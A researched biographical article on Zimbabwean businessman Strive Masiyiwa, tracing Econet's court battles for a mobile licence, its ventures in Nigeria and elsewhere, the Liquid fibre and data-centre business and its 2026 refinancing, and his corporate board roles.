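# Strive Masiyiwa: from founding Econet to chairing Cassava Technologies

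## Engineering training and the fight for a mobile licence in Zimbabwe

Strive Masiyiwa (born 1961) is a Zimbabwean engineer and businessman. He founded Econet, a mobile phone group, and is executive chairman of Cassava Technologies, a London-based company that runs fibre-optic networks and data centres in Africa and rents out Nvidia chips for AI. He became widely known in the 1990s through a five-year legal dispute with the Zimbabwean state over a licence to run a mobile network.

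The most detailed account of those years is S. Ramakrishna Velamuri's *Resisting political corruption*, a case study that The Insider, a Zimbabwean political and business bulletin, ran in instalments. Velamuri, a professor of entrepreneurship in Shanghai, relied heavily on interviews with Masiyiwa and with Econet's employees, lawyers and backers, and drew the government's side mostly from newspapers. In an editor's note, The Insider declined to vouch for the study's truth. Readers can check parts of the study against law reports and press stories from the time.

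### An engineer with state contracts

Masiyiwa went to primary school in Zambia and secondary school in Scotland. According to Velamuri, he then returned to Africa to join the war against white rule, but a senior officer told him that the war was nearly won and the country would need people to rebuild it. He took a degree in electrical and electronic engineering at the University of Wales and worked briefly in the computer industry in Cambridge. In 1984 he returned to Zimbabwe to join the Posts and Telecommunications Corporation (PTC), the state telephone monopoly, as a senior engineer. Politics drove many of the PTC's decisions. Masiyiwa once worked on a 200-line exchange for a village with three subscribers, including the police station and a crocodile farm.

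According to Velamuri, Masiyiwa wanted to build his own house with a staff loan, but the PTC refused because he had no construction experience. To get some, he set up a contracting company, Retrofit Engineering, in 1987 while still employed there. He advertised in the classifieds under his mother's telephone number and kept his job for another year or two. In the popular version of the story, he quit the PTC and started a firm with $75.

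In June 1990 agents of the Central Intelligence Organisation seized Masiyiwa at gunpoint, interrogated him and let him go the same night. Accounts conflict on why. Within months he joined a delegation of black businessmen that met President Robert Mugabe, and he became the first secretary general of the IBDC, a lobby for black-owned business. The lobby won state-backed loans and a rule that offered smaller construction contracts to indigenous firms first. Retrofit gained from these connections. It became the country's largest electrical engineering company, with revenue of about Z$100 million a year at its peak. It worked mainly for the armed forces and also had the contract for Mugabe's rural home. Masiyiwa readily admitted to Velamuri that his stand against patronage came later.

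### Whether the monopoly covered radio

Masiyiwa had followed mobile telephony since his PTC days. He expected it to be the first part of the industry to open to private firms, because a radio network can be built without digging up the streets. In 1993, Velamuri writes, Standard Chartered's merchant-banking arm in Zimbabwe agreed to lend Retrofit Z$120 million, the largest loan it had ever approved, and proposed a joint venture to the PTC on Retrofit's behalf. In *Strive Masiyiwa's Narration of Court Battles in Establishing Econet*, a series of Facebook posts, Masiyiwa writes that the offer was 51 per cent for the PTC and 49 per cent for himself, and that he would raise all the money.

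PTC officials replied that Zimbabwe had no demand for cellular phones. Masiyiwa then reached an agreement with Telecel International, which had cellular businesses in six African countries, and in July 1993 Retrofit asked for its own licence. The PTC, which was also the regulator, answered that it could not license a private firm because its governing Act of Parliament gave it a monopoly over telecommunications.

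Retrofit's lawyers looked for a gap in that Act. Judith O'Neill, a New York telecommunications lawyer, found a clause on radio transmission that seemed to limit the monopoly. The advocate Adrian de Bourbon then argued in the High Court that a separate statute, the Radiocommunication Services Act, allowed for the PTC to license other operators. Much of the argument was about the technical difference between sending a signal through a cable and through the air.

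In January 1994 Judge Gibson ruled for Retrofit and gave the PTC two months to consider issuing a licence, though Masiyiwa remembers an order to hand over the frequencies immediately. The PTC appealed, and in June 1994 the Supreme Court reversed the ruling, holding that the monopoly extended to cellular telephones and that the radio statute did not cover them. Retrofit could not appeal further on the meaning of the Act.

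### The free-expression case

The remaining option was to challenge the Act itself. A man who had been at the Lancaster House talks, which settled Zimbabwe's independence constitution, suggested that Masiyiwa look at section 20 of that constitution. It protected freedom of expression, including the freedom to receive and impart information without hindrance. De Bourbon saw how the argument could work but, according to Velamuri, advised against it because Masiyiwa would be fighting the whole government rather than just a state company. Retrofit filed the case in December 1994.

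The Supreme Court reasoned that section 20 protects the exchange of information, so the state interferes with that right if it interferes with the means of exchange. It drew on *Autronic*, a 1990 decision of the European Court of Human Rights. A telephone is one such means, so a law that allows only one telephone supplier, when that supplier leaves most of the population without a telephone, hinders people in receiving and imparting information.

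An argument of this kind depends on how bad the supplier is, and Retrofit had plenty of evidence. Zimbabwe had 145,000 telephones, or 1.3 for every 100 people. More than 95,000 applicants were waiting for a line, and a caller needed five tries on average to get through. *Freedom of Expression in Zimbabwe and the Telecommunications Monopoly* (1997), a law journal note on the case, gives similar figures of 1.4 lines per 100 inhabitants and a call completion rate below 30 per cent. The mostly rich countries of the OECD averaged 42.6 lines per 100 in 1989 and completed well over 95 per cent of calls. The PTC conceded that its service was "markedly inadequate". The court concluded that the PTC would need 14 years to clear the backlog at its current pace, which works out at fewer than 7,000 new lines a year.

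On 29 August 1995, in *Retrofit (Pvt) Ltd v PTC & Anor* (1995), five judges of the Supreme Court of Zimbabwe under Chief Justice Anthony Gubbay held that the telecommunications monopoly violated the right to free expression in section 20(1) of the constitution. They wrote that monopolising telecommunications and then supplying a network "of notorious worth" to a small part of the population manifestly interfered with that right. The ruling did not end the monopoly immediately, because the constitution allowed limits on free expression that were reasonably justifiable in a democratic society. The judges therefore issued a provisional order and gave the minister of information until 6 December to show why it should not become final.

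The state argued that competition would reduce the PTC's profits and leave it unable to provide an adequate service. The Supreme Court of Zimbabwe rejected this argument on 18 December in *Retrofit (Pvt) Ltd v Minister of Information, Posts & Telecomunications* (1995), holding that lost profits did not justify restricting freedom of expression. The judges also found no rational connection between the monopoly and its stated objectives, a finding that is easy to understand given the PTC's 14-year queue. They further found that a monopoly was not the least drastic means of reaching those objectives. Even if the PTC's finances deserved protection, the state could have protected them without banning all other telephone providers.

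The defence had precedents abroad. In 1988 the Australian government had given almost all the same reasons for keeping a state monopoly over much of its telecommunications infrastructure, and in 1987 the European Commission had accepted that rivals might skim off the profitable customers. An Irish judge, considering a postal monopoly, had preferred to speak of a separate right to communicate rather than freedom of expression. *Freedom of Expression in Zimbabwe and the Telecommunications Monopoly*, which collects these comparisons, also raises the question of whether free speech is an appropriate way to assert what is really an economic liberty. That is a fair question about Retrofit, which wanted to sell a service. Still, the company won even though Zimbabwean law required the challenger to prove that a limit on a right was unjustified. In Canada or South Africa, the state would have had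 to justify the limit.

Later accounts often get details of the case wrong. *Paying the political price*, Raath's (1997) report for the Mail & Guardian in Johannesburg, places the victory in the High Court in December 1994, which is when Retrofit filed. Masiyiwa and The Christian Science Monitor's *How one entrepreneur beat corruption* (2000) credit the "Constitutional Court", but the Supreme Court made the ruling, on a constitutional application. Velamuri dates the final ruling to 6 December, which was the day of the hearing.

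### The decree of February 1996

By then the PTC had changed its mind about demand. The Herald's *PTC mum on launch of cellular service* (1995) reported that the corporation had advertised for a cellular supplier in November 1994 and promised service by the following September. The government cancelled that tender after companies protested that only Nordic suppliers could qualify, and the PTC issued a new one.

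The frequencies then available for GSM, the digital mobile standard of the time, had room for only two operators. The PTC took one slot. Velamuri writes that the ruling party, ZANU-PF, took the other and bought equipment on credit from Ericsson, the Swedish manufacturer. Masiyiwa obtained an injunction against its use, and Ericsson moved the equipment to a warehouse in Durban. After the December ruling, Masiyiwa bought the equipment with a deposit of US$1 million. Telecel provided the money in return for 40 per cent of Econet, which he had formed in August 1994 and which now held the telecommunications venture.

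The licence fight led Masiyiwa to sell Retrofit. He says that more than 80 per cent of its projects were for the government, which took them away. Velamuri dates this to soon after the constitutional filing of December 1994, but in Masiyiwa's account the company prospered until February 1996, and he then sold his businesses within two weeks. According to Velamuri, the buyer was TA Holdings, Retrofit's largest supplier, which was happy to leave the telecommunications side out of the deal because it looked like a political liability.

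Early in 1996 Masiyiwa heard that Mugabe was about to reverse the court's decision by decree. De Bourbon advised that if Econet was already transmitting when the decree came out, it could claim a prior right to its frequency. Engineers rushed to start transmitting in Harare, and on 2 February Econet announced in the newspapers that it had a GSM network and that nobody else was operating in the band. Three days later Mugabe used presidential powers meant for national emergencies to make it an offence for anyone except the PTC to run a cellular network without a new licence.

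Velamuri records that Mugabe told Newsweek he was not out to get Masiyiwa and wanted other interested parties to have an equal chance. His argument had some merit, since one slot was left and Econet was trying to secure it by getting there first. But the rules did not treat everyone equally, because the PTC could carry on without a licence.

Telecel then changed sides. According to Velamuri, members of the government pressed it to ask for its money back and promised it the second licence in return. Telecel's new local partners included Leo Mugabe, the president's nephew. Ericsson converted Econet's deposit into a loan, and the South African operator MTN took an option on 40 per cent of Econet. Raath gives MTN's share as 30 per cent and adds that, according to Masiyiwa, none of Econet's money had come from there.

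Econet challenged the decree in April 1996. Parliament, where the ruling party held nearly every seat, then amended the telecommunications law, and the government reissued the rules under it. Econet had to withdraw its case and bring another. In September the PTC opened its own mobile service in Harare with 2,000 lines.

The Supreme Court ruled on 18 December 1996, in a decision that the High Court of Zimbabwe (2007) later summarised in a judgment on a different dispute. The judges found that the rules favoured the PTC and delayed its competitors, that the minister was in no hurry to apply them, and that all this breached section 20 again. Gubbay saw "a distinct element of unfairness in the delay". The judges left the rules in place because striking them down would have left no licensing framework, which would not have helped Econet. They gave Joyce Mujuru, who had recently taken over the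 ministry, until the end of February 1997 to complete the licensing. If she did not, Econet would count as licensed for three years. So the court agreed with the government that operators needed a licensing process, but rejected the way the government was running it.

### The tender

Six companies bid for the second licence. Without waiting for the result, Econet returned to the Supreme Court in January 1997 to seek confirmation that it already had a licence. The court gave Mujuru until 26 February to answer, but she missed the deadline, according to press reports cited by Velamuri. Masiyiwa then withdrew the application, saying he had assurances from the highest office in the land.

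The assurances came through Joshua Nkomo, the elderly vice president and a veteran of the independence struggle. According to Masiyiwa, Nkomo sent for him, wept at what he heard, confronted Mugabe in a cabinet meeting and came away with a promise of a third licence. Masiyiwa is the only source for that account, but the Financial Gazette reported on 6 March 1997 that Nkomo, as acting president, had written to Mujuru that Mugabe wanted Econet licensed as one of three operators. Mujuru said she knew of no such instruction. She announced that Telecel had won and that the losing bidders could have 15 to 20 per cent of the shares. Other press reports said Mugabe had told her hours earlier to ignore Nkomo. Nkomo threatened to resign. Masiyiwa refused to share a company with the other bidders, and without the court application he had lost his quickest route to a licence.

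Mujuru blamed Econet for the delay, complaining in an affidavit of its "constant barrage of litigation". Econet's injunction had indeed kept the ruling party's equipment idle in 1995, and in February 1997 the High Court had barred the ministry from allocating frequencies to anyone else. But the decree stopped a network that Econet says was ready to open, and the Supreme Court had already held the ministry responsible for going slowly. Mugabe gave a further reason in Paris on 8 March. He said that telecommunications was a sensitive field in which the government would keep a role, and that one person seemed to think help from foreign companies gave him a right to the licence.

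Econet's staff analysed Telecel's bid and sent the Government Tender Board a letter of about 100 pages. According to Velamuri, they objected that the tender specified GSM while Telecel had offered CDMA, an incompatible technology, and that Telecel had wrongly called itself the largest cellular operator in Africa. Marion Moore, Econet's finance chief, recalled that Telecel's three-page marketing plan scored about 70 per cent, while Econet's 56-page plan scored about 25. There was also a conflict of interest, as James Makamba, a leading figure in Telecel's consortium, had been in business with Mujuru's husband, and the bid reportedly named the minister as his referee.

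The board's chairman told Telecel to stop work and asked Mujuru to answer the letter point by point. She refused, saying the board had no power to suspend a licence. Econet challenged the award in the High Court, where the board had to file its records in late April. These showed that the board had originally recommended a joint licence, split equally between Telecel and Econet, and that Charles Utete, the secretary in the president's office, had allegedly told it to leave Econet out. Utete denied this.

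On 24 May Mujuru conceded that the tender was flawed and said she would not contest an order setting it aside. But she wanted the bids re-evaluated and accused Econet's officers of infiltrating and manipulating the board. Nothing in Velamuri's study supports the charge of manipulation, but she may have been right about infiltration. A few weeks earlier Masiyiwa had told Raath that he did not have to do a thing to learn what happened in government meetings, because messengers and every other possible source told him.

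Then one of Econet's lawyers added up the marks. According to Velamuri, the board had added them incorrectly, and Econet would have won narrowly with the correct total. The Christian Science Monitor reports instead that documents in a brown envelope proved that a corrupt official had docked 20 per cent from Econet's score. The two accounts may describe the same discrepancy, but Velamuri, who examined the affair at greater length, does not allege that anyone altered the score on purpose.

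The stories of bribery in the dispute rest on Masiyiwa's word. He told Raath that in August 1994 a cabinet minister and a member of the ruling party's politburo drove him to their suite in Harare, wrote US$400,000 on a scrap of paper, and asked for that sum and a large share of Econet. Raath was inclined to believe him but warned readers that there were no witnesses and "not a scrap of evidence". In the Christian Science Monitor's version three years later, a middleman named the price, consulted ministers in an adjoining office and returned with an offer of instalments. Velamuri repeats the later version from a press article, so he adds no independent support for it. Nobody has publicly named the officials.

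Econet nearly ran out of money during these months. Rudnick, one of its lawyers, told Velamuri that the government's lawyers tried to buy its unpaid debts to have it liquidated, and a friendly banker, Nigel Chanakira, paid off the creditors. An American missionary persuaded church members to pay Z$10,000 each for telephone lines that did not yet exist. About 4,000 students marched in Harare against corruption in public tenders.

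The High Court heard the case in September 1997. On 31 December Justice Wilson Sandura, who had also taken part in both constitutional rulings of 1995, revoked Telecel's licence and awarded it to Econet. Velamuri does not give Sandura's reasons, so it is hard to tell how much the miscounted marks mattered. A new minister, Chen Chimutengwende, accepted the ruling within weeks, but Telecel appealed and argued its case in newspaper advertisements. According to The Insider's *Telecel*, the company presented itself as a partnership with war veterans, businesswomen and miners, and argued that competition would benefit everyone. The bulletin pointed out that Telecel had not wanted a third network when it held the second licence, and had missed its own target of launching by September 1997.

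On 18 February 1998 the cabinet gave Telecel a third licence without a tender, and Telecel dropped its appeal. The award is hard to reconcile with Mugabe's statement two years earlier that the decree was meant to give all bidders an equal chance.

Sam Takavarasha Jr. and John Makumbe of the University of Zimbabwe argued that the repression of Econet during the five-year dispute slowed economic development and reduced Zimbabweans' political and social freedom, according to a summary of their paper in The Zimbabwean, *Econet's struggle for survival* (2012). Econet won because judges were willing to rule against the president, and Velamuri gives their independence much of the credit. Some twenty years after the dispute, the Zimbabwean lawyer Magaisa warned in the commentary *Econet & Telecel* that the courts had since changed fundamentally.

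The ministry did not sign Econet's licence until July 1998, after a consortium that included the company had won one in Botswana. About 30,000 people were waiting for a connection when Econet opened. The company had assets of about US$13 million, mostly base stations and capitalised start-up costs. Because it had far more short-term debt than cash, it sought money through a stock market listing, not long before Masiyiwa left Zimbabwe.

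## Econet outside Zimbabwe and the Liquid fibre network

Econet overtook the PTC's mobile service within three months of opening in July 1998, although the PTC had started almost two years earlier. Velamuri's study in The Insider attributes this partly to public goodwill after the court cases and partly to prepaid service, in which customers buy airtime before they use it. Masiyiwa thought prepaid suited African customers because the operator did not have to check credit or chase unpaid bills. The technology was so new that Econet had to go to Israel for it. By June 1999 the company had 63,000 subscribers, compared with a forecast of 34,000, and 55 per cent of the market. It also made a profit in its first year, when mobile operators usually needed three years to do so.

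When Econet listed on the stock market in September 1998, investors applied for more shares than it was selling. But during the campaign to sell the shares, Mugabe sent troops to the war in the Democratic Republic of Congo, and the currency collapsed. A US dollar cost about 18 Zimbabwean dollars in July and 38 by the end of September. Econet had raised local currency to buy imported equipment, so it could afford only about half of what it had planned. Rural coverage suffered first, and then the city networks became congested.

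In 2000 Econet cut back sales of prepaid lines, its most popular product, because the network could not serve everyone and contract customers used more airtime. Masiyiwa told Velamuri that he did this deliberately and that prepaid lines ended up on the black market as a result.

### The move to Johannesburg

Velamuri gives two explanations for Masiyiwa leaving Zimbabwe in 2000, one of them political. In February the government held a referendum on a new constitution, and Econet's subscribers sent each other the text message "No Fuel No Forex Vote No" hundreds of thousands of times. By the time the government lost, Masiyiwa had investigated and concluded that subscribers had started the message themselves, but Mugabe reportedly believed that he was helping the opposition. Masiyiwa then heard that Mugabe had said Masiyiwa should be eliminated, and sympathetic security police advised him to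 leave. The government denied that Mugabe had said this.

The other explanation is commercial. In the same month, Econet's management decided the company depended too heavily on one country. Masiyiwa sent Nic Rudnick, one of the lawyers from the licence dispute, to Johannesburg with a colleague to open an office, and then moved into a hotel down the road. According to The Insider, he wanted access to capital, international skills, experienced managers, banks used to multinational companies, and the African airport served by the most international airlines. Shareholders in Harare were furious that he was leaving two years after the launch.

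Both explanations are probably true. A threat would explain why Masiyiwa went himself and went soon, but not why he moved the company's management and changed its stated mission from serving the peoples of Zimbabwe to serving those of Africa. The commercial explanation is also better documented, since Masiyiwa heard of the threat second-hand.

Zimbabwe's exchange controls prevented Masiyiwa from taking capital out of the country, so the business abroad had experience and staff but very little money of its own. This became a serious problem within a year.

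### Nigeria

In January 2001 a consortium that included Econet won one of three mobile licences in Nigeria, a country of 120 million people, for US$285 million. The auction rules required experience of running a GSM network, which Econet provided. Econet was supposed to own 40 per cent of the new company, Econet Wireless Nigeria, but it could not raise the money, so it settled for 5 per cent and a contract to manage the business for a fee. In Ripples Nigeria's *Tech investor, Victor Asemota, reacts to Tinubu's claim over Econet*, Asemota likewise says that Lagos State invested only after Econet had failed to pay for its 40 per cent.

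Masiyiwa leaves this out of the account he published on his blog many years later, which appears in Techpoint Africa's *Econet founder reveals story behind company's downfall in Nigeria*. A 5 per cent shareholder can easily be outvoted, but he writes that the stake was fine because it was part of "a very big pie", and that Econet also received 3 per cent of turnover as its fee.

The network was a commercial success, with 415,000 subscribers by June 2002, about half the market and three times as many as Econet had in Zimbabwe. Forty of its 66 expatriate staff were Zimbabweans. Econet could pay them in hard currency and might otherwise have lost them to emigration.

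By April 2003 the Nigerian company badly needed money. According to a timeline in Computerwoche, its board agreed, with one director against, that Econet would buy 40 million new shares and hold up to 33 per cent. The timeline gives the price as 150 million rand, probably a mistake for US dollars, because Velamuri records a plan to invest US$150 million and raise Econet's stake to 37 per cent. A few weeks later Alan Knott-Craig, chief executive of the South African operator Vodacom, wrote to a director asking for the board's support instead. The Nigerian company accepted Vodacom's offer. Econet sued Vodacom in October 2003, as the Mail & Guardian reported, and sought arbitration in England over its management contract.

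Masiyiwa says the real reason for the break was his refusal to pay bribes. In his account, he was told to pay US$9 million to senior state politicians who had helped raise the licence fee. James Ibori, the governor of Delta State, wanted US$4.5 million of this for himself and threatened to chase Econet out of the country. Masiyiwa refused, and the shareholders voted to end Econet's contract at a meeting that Ibori attended. Econet withdrew 200 people, including family members, and losing the contract almost bankrupted the group.

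This account comes from Masiyiwa alone, and he had a great deal of money at stake in the dispute. He was already making these claims in 2004, when ITWeb reported his allegation that certain "brokerage fees" were really bribes and his claim that Econet had warned Vodacom about them before Vodacom got involved.

Vodacom and Masiyiwa agreed that there had been improper payments, but only Masiyiwa called them bribes. Vodacom signed a five-year management agreement in 2004 and pulled out two months later. According to the Mail & Guardian's *Vodacom* (2004), it had found serious lapses in corporate governance but no evidence of corruption. *Vodacom reiterates reasons for withdrawal* (Whitford, 2004) reports Knott-Craig's explanation that the Nigerian company, by then renamed Vee Networks, had paid brokerage fees after agreeing not to. Vee Networks disputed this.

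In *Re*, a later instalment, Masiyiwa writes that he reported the payments to the US Justice Department, and that the foreign operator's parent company then dismissed all the senior executives it had sent to Nigeria, who left in a hurry. He does not name the operator, but it can only be Vodacom. His story is weak here, because ITWeb reported at the time that one Vodacom director had resigned and that another executive, Willem Swart, had left Vodacom to become chief executive of Vee Networks.

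*VMobile directors charged with corruption* (Weidemann, 2004) reported that Nigeria's Economic and Financial Crimes Commission charged three of the company's directors with corruption in November 2004. Ibori later pleaded guilty in London to frauds of nearly £50 million. These included a US$37 million fraud over the sale of shares in the same mobile company, according to The Independent's *Ex-governor James Ibori admits Nigeria fraud*. That is a different offence from demanding a bribe from Econet, but it makes Masiyiwa's description of him easier to believe.

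### The right of first refusal

Econet still held its 5 per cent, which gave it a right of pre-emption under a shareholders' agreement of April 2002. Any shareholder who wanted to sell had to offer the shares to the others first, on the same terms. The others had 15 days to accept and 30 days from the original notice to pay. If they did not, the seller could sell to an outside buyer.

In April 2006 Celtel, a Dutch-registered company with mobile networks across Africa, offered about US$1.2 billion for the other shareholders' stakes. The English court record shows that the sellers sent Econet an offer on Celtel's terms, which contradicts Masiyiwa's written claim that they "simply ignored" Econet's right of first refusal. Econet received the offer on 18 April, accepted it unconditionally on 2 May, and then had until 18 May to pay US$1,215,823,497.60 into an escrow account.

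On 11 May Econet asked for more time, saying the transaction documents were not in an acceptable form. The sellers refused. Four days later Econet went to the High Court in London without telling them and obtained an injunction against the sale, relying on an affidavit that it had access to the money. Morison (2006), in *Econet Wireless Ltd v Vee Networks Ltd & Ors*, lifted the injunction ten days later and was scathing about it in his written reasons. Even on Econet's own figures, the funds were US$90 million short. The US$400 million of equity depended on conditions, and lenders had not contractually committed to US$475 million of the debt. Morison found that the first judge had been "seriously misled", and that the injunction had in effect given Econet the extra time the sellers had refused. He also held that any arbitration belonged in Nigeria.

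Celtel got its 65 per cent, and Econet took the dispute to arbitration in Lagos. In December 2011 the tribunal, made up of senior Nigerian and English lawyers, found that the sellers and Celtel had breached the shareholders' agreement in several ways and owed Econet compensation. Econet (2012) announced this result and reported that a Nigerian court had confirmed Econet's 5 per cent stake. The tribunal's finding is hard to reconcile with Morison's view that Econet had no arguable case for breach of contract, but Morison was deciding only whether to keep a temporary injunction, while the tribunal heard the merits. Econet's announcement gives the tribunal's conclusion but not its reasoning, so it does not explain how the tribunal treated the missed payment.

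By then the Nigerian network belonged to the Indian operator Bharti Airtel, which had bought the African business of Zain, Celtel's parent company, in 2010. Airtel asked the High Court in Lagos to set the award aside. The court refused in October 2012, according to Econet's *Lagos High Court rejects Bharti Application to set aside Tribunal Award* (2012). Econet put its claim at more than US$3 billion.

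The tribunal's final award gave Econet far less, a nine-figure sum plus costs and interest, according to Freshfields' *A long fight for justice* (2024). If the award was in dollars, that sum was below US$1 billion. Freshfields was Econet's law firm and published the account to advertise its work, but the account is informative about the effort involved. Forming the tribunal took nearly two years, the closing submissions ran to nearly 800 pages, and Econet's valuation expert died three weeks before a hearing.

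Bharti Airtel announced in its 2015–16 financial year that it had settled all disputes with Econet, but did not give the amount. It disclosed that Zain would pay Airtel about US$129 million for the Nigerian litigation and some tax claims. Techzim's *Econet settles for $127 million, offloads 4,2% stake* reports that Econet sold its remaining shares in the Nigerian company to Airtel for US$127 million and treats this as the settlement. If so, Econet received about 4 per cent of what it had claimed and also gave up its shares.

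### Botswana, Kenya and New Zealand

By 2003 Masiyiwa had put the foreign businesses into Econet Group, a separate company registered in Botswana. He left Econet Zimbabwe out because government approval would have been hard to get.

In Botswana, Econet belonged to the consortium behind Mascom, which had 70 per cent of the market in 2002. Econet Group held 6 per cent of Mascom and Econet Zimbabwe held 14 per cent, and Masiyiwa planned to raise the group's share to 56 per cent. Mascom was the most durable of the three investments. In 2019 MTN agreed to sell its majority stake in Mascom to Econet for US$300 million.

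In Kenya, Econet won a tender in September 2003 and received the licence in November 2004, but the information minister cancelled it 17 days later. The regulator had been pressing Econet to honour a guarantee of US$12 million for its local partners. Kenya's High Court suspended the cancellation, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Econet wins reprieve on cellphone licence* (2004). The network did not open until 2008, with the Indian group Essar as the main investor, and it closed in 2014 after Safaricom and Airtel bought its assets.

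In New Zealand, Maori interests had obtained the right to radio spectrum and chose Econet as their partner. Econet took 63 per cent of the company, which opened in 2009 as 2degrees. By then, other investors had taken over most of the funding.

### Two government orders in Zimbabwe

The government's disputes with Econet Zimbabwe continued after Masiyiwa left. One concerned the earth station in Harare that carried the company's international calls by satellite. The PTC had long argued that Econet's licence covered only domestic traffic. In late 2002 Masiyiwa bought the largest shareholding in the publisher of the Daily News, the country's only independent daily. A year later the state press accused Econet of financing subversion.

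At 6.46 pm on Friday 30 January 2004, the regulator faxed Econet an order to switch off the earth station at midnight. New regulations made the state company TelOne the only legal carrier of international calls, although Econet said TelOne lacked the capacity to take over its traffic. Econet went to court, and the following Tuesday Judge Younis Omerjee declared the regulations void because the acting minister, Jonathan Moyo, had not followed the telecommunications law. Moyo's lawyers conceded the point, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Econet survives 'bizarre' Zimbabwe govt attack* (2004).

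*Zanu-PF fails to shut down Econet Zimbabwe* (Weidemann, 2004) quotes the judge as saying that Zimbabwe should not be dragged back to the dark ages, which makes the ruling sound broader than it was. The Mail & Guardian attributes the same words to Econet's chief executive, Douglas Mboweni, which seems more likely.

On 15 January 2019 the minister of state for national security ordered every internet provider to cut its service, citing the Interception of Communications Act. The government had more than doubled fuel prices, and trade unions had called a national stay-away. Econet complied and told customers that the matter was beyond its control. Masiyiwa shared a company statement saying that local managers faced three years in prison if they refused, according to Itimu (2019), in *Econet Founder Confirms Zimbabwe's Internet Ban*. The post later disappeared from his Facebook page. When a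 second order came, Econet said its lawyers had advised it to comply until a court ruled on whether the order was legal, DW's *Amid protests Zimbabwe closes internet again* (2019) reported.

Zimbabwe Lawyers for Human Rights and the local chapter of the Media Institute of Southern Africa brought that case, with Econet among the respondents. They argued that the Act allowed the state to intercept communications but not to switch them off, and that the shutdown violated freedom of expression. Econet itself had won with a similar argument in 1995.

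On 21 January Justice Tagu suspended the orders and told the operators to restore full service. He ruled only that the minister had no power to issue the orders, because the president had kept the administration of the Act for himself. Kubatana's *The Internet Shutdown* (2019) noted that the ruling left the larger questions open, and that the government still claimed the power to shut down the internet through the correct official.

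Econet's compliance is easier to criticise from abroad, where Masiyiwa was, than from Harare, where its managers risked prison. Still, Econet left the challenge to others in 2019, although it had gone to court within days in 2004 to protect its own business.

### Liquid and the fibre network

The earth station shows why Masiyiwa's group went into fibre. Undersea cables carry most international traffic, but Zimbabwe, Zambia and Botswana are landlocked. Their operators had to use satellites, which are expensive and add a noticeable delay, or rent lines through a neighbouring country, often from a state monopoly. A company with its own cable across several borders could bring in far more traffic at a lower cost per unit.

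Liquid grew out of the group's satellite business, and Rudnick became its chief executive. A mobile operator needs scarce radio frequencies and sells small amounts of airtime to millions of people, whereas Liquid sells capacity mainly to other operators, internet providers and large businesses, usually on long contracts. Most of the cost comes at the start, in digging trenches and laying cable, and adding customers to an existing route costs little, so it makes sense to sell to everyone, including Econet's competitors. In 2012, while Econet was seeking billions of dollars from Airtel, Airtel agreed to use Liquid's fibre to connect its base stations. Techzim suggests that this deal may have helped reduce the settlement, but offers no evidence.

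Liquid's largest step was buying Neotel, South Africa's second fixed-line operator, for R6.55 billion in 2017. Royal Bafokeng Holdings, a South African investment company, took a 30 per cent stake. Vodacom had earlier tried to buy Neotel and given up. The deal gave Liquid a national network in the region's largest economy and linked it to the routes further north. By 2021 Liquid's whole network was more than 100,000 km long. TechCentral puts it at 115,000 km in 2026, in more than 25 countries.

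The group also built data centres, where banks, cloud companies and telecoms operators rent space, electricity and cooling for their servers. Customers want their servers where many cables meet, so data centres fit well with the fibre business. Liquid opened a centre in Nairobi in 2013 and acquired others in South Africa when it bought Neotel. These became a separate business, Africa Data Centres, which in 2021 announced a US$500 million plan to build ten more across the continent.

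Liquid paid for much of its growth with debt, including a US$620 million bond at 5.5 per cent interest, due in September 2026. It earned a large part of its revenue in rand and other African currencies but owed the bondholders dollars, and rating agencies counted this mismatch among its main risks. If the rand loses a fifth of its value against the dollar, a company needs a quarter more rand to pay the same dollar interest. Masiyiwa had already faced this problem at Econet Zimbabwe, which by 2002 could not afford the dollars it owed Ericsson. Ericsson threatened to withdraw its support.

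Fitch cut Liquid's rating to CCC+ in July 2024 as the repayment date approached, warning that the company might not generate enough cash to cover its debts. Moody's lowered its rating to Caa2 in November 2025. Both ratings indicate a very high risk to lenders. Liquid also had a rand loan due in February 2026, with US$131 million outstanding in August 2025.

Liquid completed the refinancing in April 2026. According to ITWeb Africa's *Liquid secures $855m recapitalisation*, the package came to US$855 million, of which US$195 million was new equity from Cassava, the parent company formed in 2021. The rest was debt: a US$300 million bond due in 2031, a dollar loan of US$150 million and a rand loan worth US$210 million. The rand loan reduces the mismatch because Liquid can repay it from its South African revenue, but more than two thirds of the new debt is still in dollars.

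The refinancing was expensive. The new bond pays 10.75 per cent, and Liquid Intelligent Technologies (2026) reported that investors, including the German development finance institution DEG, ordered two and a half times the amount on sale. Liquid will pay about US$32 million a year in interest, compared with US$34 million on the old bond, which was more than twice the size.

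## Company boards, public appointments and honours

Masiyiwa joined the board of the Rockefeller Foundation, a large American philanthropy, in 2003, the year the Nigerian network chose Vodacom over Econet. The starting date comes from the foundation's *Strive Masiyiwa*. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Strive T. Masiyiwa*, he served for 15 years, so he must have left in about 2018. By then he held several other seats, and his biographies tend to list them all together.

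The seats carry different amounts of power. A company director votes on the company's decisions and owes it legal duties, and a charity trustee has much the same role. An advisory council member gives advice, which the organisation can ignore.

### Directorships and advisory seats

Masiyiwa was a director of Unilever, the consumer goods company, though his role is sometimes taken for an advisory one. FDBusiness' *Unilever Announces New Chairman* reported that the company would nominate him for election as a non-executive director at its 2016 annual meetings. In its *Director Declaration* (2020), Unilever informed the stock exchange that he had joined another company's board, under a listing rule that covers directors. Unilever (2024) announced that he and three other non-executives had decided not to stand for re-election at the meeting on 1 May 2024.

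The other company was Netflix, which announced his appointment on 16 December 2020 (Netflix, 2020). Ted Sarandos, its co-chief executive, linked the appointment to the company's expansion in Africa. Netflix's *2026 Proxy Statement and Notice of Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2026) classes him as an independent director and credits him with expertise in technology, strategy and government relations, but not in finance or entertainment.

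He also sits on Netflix's nominating and governance committee, which vets candidates for the board. In 2025 Jay Hoag, the lead independent director, failed to win a majority of shareholders' votes and offered to resign. Netflix believed he lost the vote because he had missed more than a quarter of his meetings in 2024. Hoag took no part in the committee's discussion, and the committee recommended that the board keep him, which it did.

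Masiyiwa has a patchy attendance record at ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk scientific research. ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) shows that he went to two of four board meetings and two of three audit committee meetings in the year to March 2026. The government's chief scientific adviser was the only other non-executive who went to so few board meetings. One year is not much to judge by, and the job paid only £10,000 to £15,000. His term was due to run until April 2030, but ARIA's *Our team* page no longer lists him, so he seems to have left early.

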